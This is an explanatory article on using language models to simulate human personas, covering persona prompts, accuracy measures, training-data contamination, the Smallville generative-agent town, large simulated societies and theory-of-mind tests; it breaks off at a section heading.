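# Simulated human personas in language models

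## How a language model is made to simulate a person

A simulated persona is a description of a person that a researcher gives to a language model so that the model answers questions or acts as that person would. Psychologists, economists, political scientists and market researchers use personas in place of survey respondents and experimental subjects, mostly because this is cheap and produces answers immediately. Other researchers put personas into games and artificial towns. The practice became common around 2022 and 2023. Researchers still disagree about how much it reveals about real people, partly because "accurate" can mean several different things.

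### From predicting text to answering as someone

A large language model computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) expresses the model as a conditional probability, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which is the chance of the next token given all the tokens so far.

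The text to the right of the bar is the only part of that formula that can describe a person. If the text so far, the prompt, is an interview in which a 68-year-old retired nurse has just been asked about hospital funding, the most likely continuation is the kind of answer such a person gives in the interviews, novels and forum threads the model learned from. Replacing the nurse with a 24-year-old bond trader changes the probabilities, and therefore the answer.

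To simulate a person well, a language model needs vocabulary and the ability to keep track of what people want and know, which psychologists call theory of mind. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it too. David writes a lukewarm reference. To continue the story sensibly, a model has to keep track of the fact that both of them want the job and that Linda does not know David does.

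### What goes into the description

The simplest persona is a demographic profile. One set of prompts in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) consists of four lines giving a person's sex, age, education and income. The model fills in everything else from what it has learned about similar people. In another set, a model expands the same four facts into a biography of 120 to 150 words, with a name, an occupation, hobbies and a most memorable experience. The biography reads more like a description of a particular person, but it contains no further information about any actual person because the model made up the added details.

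A life story is longer, and researchers usually get it by interview. *Anamnesis* (2026), a platform for simulated surveys, takes open-ended questions from the American Voices Project, a real interview study, and puts them to a model trained only to predict text. The model's answers form a life history of several paragraphs. The platform then uses multiple-choice questions to determine the invented narrator's age, race or party, and selects a set of narrators whose demographic make-up matches the target population. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) uses the same kind of backstory and pairs each human participant with the demographically closest narrator. These narrators are fictional, whereas a persona built from an interview with a real person, or from that person's earlier survey answers, can aim to predict that individual.

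Giving a model more information about the people it simulates improves the overall distribution of answers much more than it improves individual predictions. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had GPT 5.4 predict how 500 members of a Dutch survey panel had answered questions in 2023. With no information about the person, the model matched 47.8% of the answers. With 34 background facts it matched 50.7%, and with a written profile plus the person's most relevant earlier answers, 53.1%. As the information increased, a standard measure of the distance between the simulated and real distributions of answers fell by about two fifths.

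A generative agent has a memory that grows, unlike a profile or life story, which stays fixed once written. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, started each of 25 characters in a simulated town from a single paragraph. Their software then stored what happened to each character and added the relevant records to later prompts. The model stays the same during such a run, and only its prompt changes. Simulated experiments can also use memory. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that keeps every question and answer in a participant's context by default, but lets the researcher switch this off for a single question so that it does not affect later answers.

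### What instruction tuning changes

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant, which produces an instruction-tuned model. To simulate a person with a base model, a researcher writes the opening of an interview and has the model continue it. Most studies have instead told an instruction-tuned model whom to play, which is far more convenient.

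According to Marks and colleagues, this later training also refines one character, the Assistant, out of the many that a base model can produce. A request for the retired nurse may then yield the Assistant's impression of a retired nurse. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested what difference this makes, using three pairs of open base and tuned models released in 2025 and 59 economics questions from a Pew survey. In one task, the model answered repeatedly as a respondent and the researchers tallied the answers. In the other, the model directly estimated what share of people would choose each option. For the largest pair, Olmo 3 with 32 billion parameters, the tally from the base model had an error of 0.44 and the tally from the tuned model 0.64, on a scale where treating every option as equally popular scores 0.58. When asked for the shares directly, the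 tuned model did better, with an error of 0.35 against the base model's 0.46. Apparently a tuned model can have decent information about what a population thinks and still simulate its answers less accurately than if it had treated every option as equally popular.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found an effect in the same direction in a much larger collection, Psych-201, which holds the responses of 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychological experiments. They measured the probability each model assigned to people's actual responses. Base models predicted these responses better than their tuned versions did in almost every pairing. The average gap for instruction tuning was small, at 0.11 standard deviations, but in the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Further training does not always make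 predictions worse. Centaur, a model that researchers had tuned on data from human experiments, predicted people's responses better than it had before tuning, even on tasks outside its training. The effect seems to depend on what developers train for. It is unknown whether the pattern holds for the strongest commercial models, because their developers do not release the base versions.

### Writing a character without being one

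Shanahan and colleagues propose describing this as role-play. The nurse in the interview has opinions about hospitals in the way a character in a novel does. The model produces the nurse's words, but we don't need to assume that it shares the nurse's opinions or has any opinions at all.

They add that a model is closer to an improvising actor than to one who has studied a part, and they illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A model that has agreed to "think of an object" has not picked one. It gives answers that fit its earlier answers, and if the player has it generate the final reveal again, it may name a different object that fits just as well. Similarly, a persona prompt narrows the range of possible people without settling on one, so two runs of the same prompt for a nurse can produce two different nurses. Marks and colleagues prefer to compare the model to an author, but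 they say they are unsure how complete the comparison is, in particular whether a trained model has any agency apart from the character it writes.

The distinction matters for research because an author knows things that the character does not. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) told personas played by GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models that they had never heard of certain obscure products, such as psyllium husk. When the researchers asked two of the models, in character, whether they knew the product, neither claimed to in any of 96 questions. Yet across five models, the personas rated real products with a good record 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than invented ones with similar-looking names ("Psyllyer humb"). Some of that gap could come from the look of the names, since the matching was imperfect. Still, researchers clearly can't verify that a persona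 is staying in character by asking it.

### Four claims about a simulation

Simulated people are older than language models. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling published a model in which households of two kinds moved whenever too few of their neighbours were of their own kind. Even fairly mild preferences produced sharply divided neighbourhoods. Social scientists later built many such agent-based models, in which small programs follow if-then rules, and game designers scripted the characters of *The Sims* in a similar way. Anyone can inspect the rules of such a program. But Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, recount that modellers often chose rules because they seemed sensible, with no data behind them, and that the simulated people had few beliefs or memories. Several sets of rules can also produce the same overall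 pattern, so a model that reproduces segregation shows only one way it could arise. Language models can simulate flexible, talkative characters without hand-written rules, but nobody can tell by inspection why a character did what it did.

The least demanding claim about a simulation is that its behaviour is believable. This was the stated aim of Park and colleagues, and it is all that a game needs. Of 35 simulations that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed, 15 were assessed by subjective judgement alone, sometimes that of another language model. Since these models are best at producing fluent, plausible text, believability is weak evidence for any stronger claim.

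A researcher may instead claim an aggregate match, meaning that simulated totals, averages or distributions agree with human ones. An individual match is agreement between each simulated person's answers and those of the real person represented. It is easy to have the one without the other. Take ten people and a yes-or-no question:

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
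| Real answer | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Simulated answer | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Six of the ten real people say yes, and so do six of the ten simulated people, so the totals match. But the simulation is right only about persons 5 and 6, which is the worst possible score for a simulation with the correct total. A rule that answers yes for everybody would be right about six people but would miss the total by 40 percentage points.

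A study that reports only totals doesn't show how well a model simulates individuals. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 52 empirical papers that used models as stand-ins for people. Thirty-five compared only averages, 11 compared whole distributions, and six compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions.

The most ambitious claim is that the simulation reproduces the process behind people's behaviour, so that its answers change for the same reasons theirs do. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, using a repeated game on a network, copied from an experiment with human players. Two neighbours who cooperate get 7 points each. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets nothing; if both defect, neither gets anything. In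 the simulation, run on Meta's Llama 4 (2025), cooperation dropped early and then levelled off, as it had among people. But the simulated players varied less than the humans. On a regular grid, their cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, compared with 17 for the humans. They also responded differently to what their neighbours had just done. The similarity in the overall curve is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had picked Llama 4 from nine models for having the closest average. Predicting what would happen under new payoffs requires getting the process right, since a match with past totals gives no assurance that the simulation will match people in a different game.

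### Error, correlation and the retest ceiling

Average error is the simplest measure of how closely a simulation matches aggregate results. It is the average gap between the simulated and real percentages across all questions, ignoring whether the simulated figure is too high or too low. If 20%, 50% and 80% of people say yes to three questions and the simulation gives 30%, 50% and 75%, the gaps are 10, 0 and 5 percentage points, so the average error is 5 percentage points.

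Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It ignores their level and spread. A simulation that gave 40%, 55% and 70% for the same questions would have a perfect correlation of 1, even though its average error would be nearly 12 points and it would halve the differences between questions.

A model's answers can correlate strongly with average human answers even when the model is poor at telling individuals apart. Ahn and colleagues examined predictions that GPT-4.1 (2025) had made from detailed records of real participants. Across 133 questions, the average simulated answer correlated 0.77 with the average human answer. To test whether the model could tell one person from another, they then subtracted each question's human average. The predictions accounted for 4.4% of the remaining variation. Predicting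 the average human answer for everyone scored better than the model, but that average is available only after surveying people.

When people are asked the same questions again a few weeks later, some of their answers change because of mood, inattention or real changes of mind. Researchers therefore treat the rate at which people repeat their own answers as a ceiling for a simulation's accuracy. They divide the simulation's accuracy by this repeat rate to get its normalised accuracy. If people repeat 80% of their answers and a simulation matches 60%, its normalised accuracy is 0.75. This correction is fair, but it can make a simulation look better than it is. In the ten-person example, the rule that answers yes for everybody would also score 0.75 with the same repeat rate, even though it uses no information about anyone.

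Human retest consistency also sets a ceiling for correlations. In *Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026), language models turned real people's personality scores into life-story interviews, and a blind reading of the interviews recovered the scores with a correlation of 0.75, or 85% of the human retest figure. The interviews evidently preserved the personality profiles, but this result doesn't show whether the real people would have told the same stories.

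### When the test was in the training data

All these measures depend on the model not having already seen the answers. Its training text can include published surveys, articles about famous experiments, and the test sets themselves. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes a simple check for this. One problem in a well-known set of school mathematics questions contains the words "Jerica is twice Louis' age." If a model given only "Jerica is" completes the sentence exactly, it has very likely memorised the problem, and a correct solution is then little evidence of how it would do on a fresh one. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of language-model research in computer security, found data leakage of this general kind in 57% of the papers it covers.

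Contamination also affects simulations of people, because a model can learn published findings as well as test items from its training data. Larooij and Törnberg warn that a pattern that seems to emerge among simulated people may be one the model learned from the scientific literature. Törnberg and Christopher Barrie raised this objection to an experiment in which populations of models developed shared conventions. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), written by the experimenters, agrees that contamination is an important problem for such work but denies that it explains their result.

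If the scenarios in a test were in the model's training data and the ones a researcher cares about were not, the measured accuracy overstates how well the model will generalise to them. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) therefore advise anyone who wants to substitute a model for people to use one with documented training data, or to study only settings newer than the model's training cut-off. They cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with human subjects, only one of which had tested its models on new scenarios.

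## Twenty-five agents with memories in a simulated town

Smallville, the town that Park and colleagues built in 2023, looks like a simple video game. Its 25 residents are small cartoon figures who walk around a map with houses, a college dormitory, a café, a bar, a park and a pharmacy. At each time step, a language model writes a sentence about what a resident is doing, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is checking her emails", and ordinary game software turns the sentence into movement on the map. The model was GPT-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT several generations behind the models of December 2026.

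Many later generative agents follow the Smallville design or simplify it. In that design, the software picks out a few relevant memories for each prompt, because after two days in town an agent has had far more experiences than fit. A summary of them would fit, but it loses what made the agent distinctive. When the researchers asked Isabella, who works at the café, what she was passionate about, her answer from a summary mentioned projects, events and cleanliness. When she was given selected memories instead, she talked about making people feel welcome and planning a Valentine's Day party.

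### How an agent remembers

For each agent, the software keeps a list, which Park and colleagues call the memory stream, of everything the agent has done or perceived. Each record is a plain sentence stored with the times the software created it and last retrieved it. The agent's starting paragraph supplies the first records. John Lin, the pharmacist, begins with separate memories that he loves his family, that he knows his neighbour Yuriko well, and that he likes discussing local politics with a colleague. The software also records trivial observations, such as that a refrigerator is empty.

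Whenever an agent has to act or speak, the software gives every record a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of game hours since the software last retrieved the record. It falls by half a percent an hour and returns to 1 each time the software retrieves the record, so frequently used memories keep a high recency score.

When the software creates a record, it asks the language model to rate the event's importance as a whole number from 1 (mundane) to 10 (poignant). The prompt gives brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10. The model gave cleaning a room a 2 and asking a crush out on a date an 8.

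Relevance measures how close the record is in meaning to the current situation. A language model converts the text of each into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents a direction in space. Texts about similar things get similar directions. The relevance score is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

Before adding the three numbers, the software rescales each of them across the agent's memories, so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then puts the top-scoring records into the prompt, as many as fit. Suppose that Maria, a student, runs into her classmate Klaus and has only three memories. The numbers here are invented:

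| Maria's memory | Hours since retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Rescaled and added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabella asked her to help decorate for a party | 10 | 0.951 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.79 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.29 |
| Klaus described his research | 48 | 0.786 | 5 | 0.8 | 0 + 0.8 + 1 = 1.80 |
| She ordered a coffee | 1 | 0.995 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1.00 |

The memory of the party ranks first, so Maria may well mention it to Klaus. This ranking depends on the rescaling. A memory's recency score falls by only about a fifth over two days, but rescaling stretches that small difference to the full range from 0 to 1. If the software had divided importance by ten and left the other two numbers alone, the memory of Klaus's research would have ranked first, by 2.09 to 2.05.

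### Reflections, plans and interruptions

An agent with only raw observations tends to mistake what it sees often for what is important. The researchers asked Klaus which acquaintance he would choose to spend an hour with. With only his observations to draw on, he picked Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he saw often but only in passing.

Park and colleagues therefore added a step called reflection. It starts when the importance scores of an agent's recent experiences add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per game day. The software shows the model the agent's 100 latest records and asks for three questions those records could answer, such as what Klaus is passionate about. It retrieves the records relevant to each question, then has the model draw general conclusions and cite the supporting records. One conclusion was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification.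 These conclusions go into the memory stream as new records, so later reflections can build on them. With these reflections, Klaus chose Maria, who was also absorbed in research.

Agents also need plans, because a model that only decides what Klaus should do right now will give him lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00, since lunch is sensible at each of those times. So the model first writes a plan for the whole day in five to eight items, based on a description of the agent and a summary of the day before. For the music student Eddy Lin, one item was to work on a composition from one o'clock to five. The model then breaks the items into hours and the hours into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes, which for Eddy include getting a snack at 4:00 and tidying up at 4:50. To save computation, the software fills in this detail only for the near future.

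Agents can drop their plans. At each time step, the software records what an agent perceives and uses the model to decide whether the agent should react. A painter who sees an easel has no need to react. But when John saw his son Eddy walking in the garden, the software retrieved the facts that Eddy was his son and was composing a piece for a class, and the model's output was that John could ask about the music. When an agent reacts, the software rewrites its plan from that minute on. If the reaction is a conversation, the model writes it line by line, basing each line on the speaker's own memories. An agent may therefore not know what its neighbours know, so researchers can follow a piece of news through the town.

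### What the 100 raters judged

To test the design, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents at the end of a two-day run. They asked 25 questions about the agents' knowledge of themselves, memories, plans, reflections and reactions to surprises ("Your breakfast is burning!"). They then recruited 100 raters online. Each rater watched a replay of one agent's life, with access to the agent's whole memory stream, and ranked five answers to each of five questions by how believable they were.

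One answer came from the full design and three came from versions with parts switched off. A paid crowdworker wrote the fifth after watching the replay and reading the agent's memories. The researchers turned the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Xbox Live has used to rank players:

| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full design | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
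| Crowdworker playing the agent | 22.95 |
| No access to the memory stream | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version without memory.

Park and colleagues also report an effect size of d = 8.16 between the top and bottom of this table, which they describe as eight standard deviations. This figure isn't comparable to an ordinary d in psychology, where 0.8 already counts as large. An ordinary d divides the difference between two averages by how much individual observations vary. The standard deviations here, all about 0.7, instead measure the uncertainty in each TrueSkill rating, which shrinks as more people rate. With ten times as many raters, d would have been much larger even if the answers had been exactly the same.

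If the researchers used TrueSkill's default settings, a gap of 8.7 points means that the full design would beat the version without memory about 93% of the time. That corresponds to an ordinary d of about 2, which is still very large. The full design would beat the version without reflections about 69% of the time, so reflection helped, but much less.

Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), an article from the university's AI institute, correctly reported that raters found the agents more believable than humans pretending to be the agents. This result is easy to misread because the humans were strangers impersonating a fictional character after watching a replay, while the software could search every record of the character's life. Park and colleagues checked the workers' answers to one question for basic quality, had four of the 25 sets rewritten,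 and said they did not intend the humans' answers to represent the best that people can do.

The experiment also tested less than some later accounts suggest. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, states that without retrieval and reflection, agents lose coherence within hours of simulated time. Park and colleagues did not test this. They ran the town once with the full design and removed parts only for the interviews, because separate runs would have diverged and been hard to compare. They think this understates the value of the full design, and it may well do so.

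### A party and an election

During the two days, the researchers tracked two pieces of news. Isabella started out intending to hold a Valentine's Day party at the café, and Sam Moore started out intending to run for mayor. By the end, 13 of the 25 agents (52%) knew about the party and eight (32%) knew that Sam was a candidate. Both counts include the agent who started the news. The researchers checked each claim against the memory streams and found a real conversation that supported it.

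The share of agent pairs who knew of each other also rose, from 17% to 74%. Six of the 453 answers about whether an agent knew somebody were false.

Isabella invited customers and friends, collected materials and got Maria to help her decorate. Maria, whom the researchers had given a crush on Klaus, asked him to come. Of the 12 agents who had heard about the party from Isabella or others, five came. Three of the other seven said they had other commitments. For example, the painter Rajiv was busy with an upcoming exhibition. The remaining four said they were interested but had made no plan to go.

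This was an engineering achievement, because nobody scripted the invitations or the date, and the party could have failed at many points. But it was one party in one run. A second run could have ended with two guests or twelve, and there is no way to tell from a single run which is typical. There was also no human town for comparison, so there is no way to tell whether 52% is too high, too low or about right.

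### Where the agents went wrong

Sometimes the software failed to retrieve what an agent had experienced. Rajiv said he hadn't been following the election closely, although he had heard about Sam's candidacy. Tom remembered that he was supposed to discuss the election with Isabella at her party, but he wasn't sure there was a party. The software had retrieved the record of one conversation but not of another.

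Agents rarely invented whole events, but they embellished what they knew. Isabella knew that Sam was running in the local election, but she added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, because the model's training data included text about the eighteenth-century economist of the same name.

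The agents were also too polite and agreeable. Mei greeted her husband formally and ended their conversation by telling him that it had been good talking to him as always. Other residents suggested that Isabella add a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event to her party. Neither idea suited her character, but she rarely refused such suggestions, and she eventually said that she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspected that this behavior came from instruction tuning, which trains assistants to be courteous and cooperative.

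Agents made some mistakes because they didn't know things that everyone in a real town would know. They walked into an occupied dormitory bathroom because they assumed it had room for several people, as most dormitory bathrooms do, and they entered shops after closing time. Several started having lunch at the bar. Better descriptions of each place could probably fix most of these mistakes. Excessive agreement is a more serious problem for social science because it affects how opinions spread, which is one of the things researchers most want to simulate.

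### Why a believable agent may be inaccurate

The raters judged whether an answer suited a character, and that judgment depends on what they expected. They could not have judged whether the agents were accurate, because Smallville's residents don't correspond to real people. There is no real John Lin whose day a researcher could compare with the simulated one. Park later built agents from interviews with real people, which makes such a comparison possible.

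Expectations can be wrong. If only a tenth of the people who heard about a neighbour's party went, but most of us imagined that about half did, a simulated town in which half went would seem more believable than an accurate one. Real people also do things that seem out of character, and a rater who saw this in a simulation might well mark it down as an error.

*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) warns that fluent, assertive language can lead evaluators to overrate the content. This could have affected the Smallville comparison, which compared a model's polished answers with answers typed by paid workers.

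Agents that are believable individually may not behave like humans as a group, because small errors that they all share do not cancel out. If every agent gives way in an argument slightly more often than a person would, each conversation may look normal, but after a few hundred conversations the whole town may agree on everything. Park took a different view, telling Stanford HAI that if individual agents are believable, "collectively they should also behave like humans."

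Park and colleagues were fairly careful about this. They compared their agents to Disney characters and wrote that generative agents should never replace real human input in studies and design. They proposed using the agents for early prototypes and to test theories that would be difficult or risky to test on people.

### Bigger societies with thinner lives

Simulating 25 agents for two days took several days and cost thousands of dollars. *OASIS* (2024) later simulated up to a million users of a social media platform, and a 2025 paper is titled *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*. Simulations of this size are affordable only if each agent uses the language model very little.

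*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) kept more of the Smallville design than most. It simulated over 10,000 agents and about 5 million interactions. The software divides each agent's memory stream into a list of events and a linked list of the agent's thoughts about them. It also stores numbers for needs such as hunger and company, the strength of six emotions, and attitudes to particular topics, all of which Smallville left to the language model. Agents also have jobs, money and a city map. When a need is unmet, the model makes a plan.

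The language model does not make every decision. When an agent wants to go out, the model chooses the kind of place and how far the agent is willing to travel, and a formula picks the destination. The probability that an agent at i goes to place j is

Pᵢⱼ = (Sⱼ / Dᵢⱼᵝ) / Σₖ (Sₖ / Dᵢₖᵝ)

where S is a place's attractiveness, D is its distance, and β sets how strongly distance puts people off. If two equally attractive cafés are 1 km and 2 km away and β is 2, the agent goes to the nearer one 80% of the time. Geographers used such "gravity models" long before language models existed. Even with this help, the model was the bottleneck. In speed tests with DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, a round with 10,000 agents took between 8 and 95 minutes, depending on how many processes ran in parallel, and the average prompt was only about 430 tokens long.

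Other projects simplify the agents further. *The Energy Society* (2026) credits Smallville's design but keeps only a log of each agent's actions, on the grounds that this is enough in a simpler setting. AgentTorch, described in MIT Media Lab's *New paper on limits of agency at AAMAS 2025*, reaches millions of agents by having the model respond for archetypes, such as an age group, instead of for each person. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* simplifies the most. It questions a language-model agent a few hundred or a few thousand times, fits a simple statistical model to the answers, and uses that model to run the society on a laptop.

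These shortcuts are reasonable if a researcher only cares about overall patterns, but they remove much of what was new about Smallville. A simulation built from fitted formulas is close to the older agent-based models, except that its rules come from a language model's behaviour, and real people may not follow those rules either.

### What the larger societies measured

Larger simulated societies have let researchers measure group behaviour. *OASIS* reproduced several patterns seen in human societies, including the spread of information and growing polarisation. Its agents were also more likely than people to follow the majority, as would be expected if Isabella's inability to say no is common among language-model agents.

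*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) studied how the personalities in a society affect its arguments. Each society had 100 agents who posted and replied for 30 rounds about topics such as gun control, and remembered only their own last ten actions and any private information. The main model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (2024). A run took about three minutes on one graphics card, so Bin Tareaf could do 991 runs, compared with one for Smallville.

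Most of these societies drifted toward agreement. In one typical run with highly agreeable agents, opinion ended up split 98 to 2. Highly neurotic agents stayed split almost evenly. Societies with more varied personalities held a wider range of opinions, but their members were less separated into camps, so varied personalities could have appeared to increase or reduce "polarisation", depending on which of the two was measured.

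The study's controls would have been useful in Smallville. Bin Tareaf asked agents for their opinions privately, to separate what they believed from what they were willing to post. Every society also discussed a neutral topic, to detect agents that gave more extreme answers to everything. And each model's personas had to match their intended personalities on a 120-item questionnaire. Bin Tareaf excluded one model whose nine personas scored in almost perfect order of agreeableness, but with the highest and lowest only 0.71 points apart on a five-point scale. Its societies behaved much the same whatever their composition. Such controls can show that personality has an effect inside the simulation, but not whether the simulated arguments resemble arguments among people.

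Movement through a city is easier to check, because phones and GPS devices record where people go. Piao and colleagues say their simulator, AgentSociety, reproduced the results of five real-world studies, on subjects including polarisation, a hurricane and universal basic income. In *When Plausible Is Not Realistic*, Santos, Viana and Silva (2026) asked the more basic question of whether its agents travel as people do. They ran about 500 agents in each of two regions, Greater Paris and Shanghai, using Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters (2024), and compared the agents' travel with that of similar numbers of real residents. They also tested CitySim, a more elaborate relative of AgentSociety, which they had to rebuild from its published description because the code is not public.

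At first sight the agents did well. They made many short trips and few long ones, and mostly stayed within a few kilometres of home or work, as people do. The errors appeared when the researchers measured how far the simulated distributions were from the real ones. For trip length, their measure is the average number of kilometres by which one would have to lengthen or shorten the simulated trips to match the real ones. In Shanghai they had enough data to draw a second sample of 500 real people, which shows how large a gap arises by chance:

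| Gap from the first real sample, Shanghai | AgentSociety | CitySim (rebuilt) | Second real sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip length | 8.7 km | 4.0 km | 0.5 km |
| Trip duration | 9.3 min | 19.3 min | 0.3 min |
| Time spent in one place | 4.8 h | 36.4 h | 0.3 h |

In Paris, AgentSociety's agents visited roughly the right districts, but often at the wrong time, with peaks of activity 3 to 12 hours off. Their days were also too simple, with too many trips back and forth between two places.

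Some of this had little to do with how well the language model understands people. Santos and colleagues found that AgentSociety could send a hungry agent anywhere on the map, including distant places that had nothing to do with food. A stronger model would not fix that. Richer characters didn't reliably help either. CitySim gives its agents hobbies and long-term goals, so that one might look for a bird-watching spot instead of just a park. Its trip lengths were closer to reality, partly because the researchers had corrected how destinations were chosen, but its agents took so long to decide what to do that they stayed at home far too much. The researchers tested only movement and switched off social contacts, so the results don't settle whether AgentSociety gets polarisation right.

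The same team then built *CityBehavEx* (Santos, Viana and Silva, 2026), a simulator that relies much less on a language model. It combines established models of human movement with small trained networks that score how well an activity suits an agent's profile and schedule. The team simulated 100,000 agents over 75 days in under an hour on one consumer graphics card, and reports a better match with real movement data. *GenWorld* (2026) also avoids calling a language model during the run. It computes the model's decisions in advance, stores them in lookup tables, and applies them to 196,608 simulated residents of Higashihiroshima, Japan. The simulated population agrees with the census, and the project checks commuting distances against mobile-phone data. One demonstration sends the residents a warning and records how they change their plans, but the project leaves calibrated forecasts of a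 real evacuation to future work.

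## Whether language models can tell what others believe

In Smallville, the language model had to infer from Maria's memories alone what the other residents knew, such as whether Klaus had already heard about the party. This takes theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, know, want or intend, and to use that to predict or choose actions. A simulated person without it would tell people news they had already heard and expect strangers to know its secrets. Researchers first tested language models for theory of mind with short stories like those psychologists use with children, and later with games.

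### The Sally and Anne story

In a false-belief task, a character holds an outdated belief, and a child must predict what the character will think or do. For example, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. When Sally comes back, she will look in the basket, because she didn't see Anne move the marble. A child who says Sally will look in the box has answered from their own knowledge of where the marble is. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, trace the task to a 1983 study by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, and write that children develop a theory of mind between the ages of four and six.

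The test works only because Sally's belief is false. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child who paid no attention to Sally's beliefs would still give the right answer.

In another version, a child discovers that a crayon box contains sweets and has to say what a friend who hasn't looked inside will expect to find. Harder versions involve second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what someone else believes. If Sally secretly watched through the window, she knows that the marble is in the box, but Anne still believes that Sally thinks it is in the basket.

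### Kosinski's tasks and Ullman's alterations

*Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) tested several models on 40 false-belief tasks. A January 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 70% of them, about as many as six-year-olds do. Nobody had trained these models to reason about beliefs, so Kosinski suggested that the ability had emerged as a by-product of learning language.

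One of the stories concerns a bag of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 (2022) continued the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate" 99% of the time, which is correct. Within weeks, Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the story so that Sam no longer had any reason to believe the label:

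| Change to the story | Probability that GPT-3.5 still answered "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her that it contains popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

GPT-3.5 did no better on altered versions of the Sally and Anne story. In one version, Mark moved a cat from a basket to a box and later came back into the room. The model answered that Mark would think the cat was in the basket.

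Ullman argued that a few such failures should outweigh many successes. If a machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, we suspect that it has memorised the easy answers rather than learned 99% of multiplication.

In a reply quoted in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), Kosinski pointed out that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks. But Kosinski also made the test much stricter. In the revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), each task consists of eight short stories. In one, a character holds a false belief. Three others are nearly identical, but the character's belief is true (because Sam looks inside the bag, for example). The remaining four repeat these stories with popcorn and chocolate swapped. The model has to complete two sentences per story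 and get all 16 right, which someone guessing between two answers would do once in 65,536 attempts.

GPT-3.5 solved only 20% of the tasks under these rules, although an older model had solved 70% of the original ones. Much of the original result evidently came from stories that a model could get right without tracking what the character knew. GPT-4 (June 2023) solved 75%. It also handled a change very similar to one of Ullman's. When a cousin told Sam to ignore the label, GPT-4 answered "popcorn" 99.6% of the time.

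Transparent containers remained a problem. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) found that GPT-4 was right about them only 20% of the time, while guessing would score 50%. They then added one missing step at a time to the story. Stating that anyone could see inside made no difference. Stating that the character looked at the container raised accuracy to 40%, and adding that she recognised what was inside raised it to 90%. When she instead recognised what the label said, accuracy was only 27%, so the improvement did not come merely from a longer story.

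Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 lacked the common-sense knowledge that people recognise what they see through a transparent container. Keller and Eisenmann take this as evidence that the model's problem was with knowledge of the physical world, not with representing beliefs. I doubt the two can be separated so neatly, because knowing that people learn things by seeing them is a basic part of theory of mind. Also, stating in the story that Anna recognises the ice cream comes close to stating what she believes.

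### People fail some of these tests too

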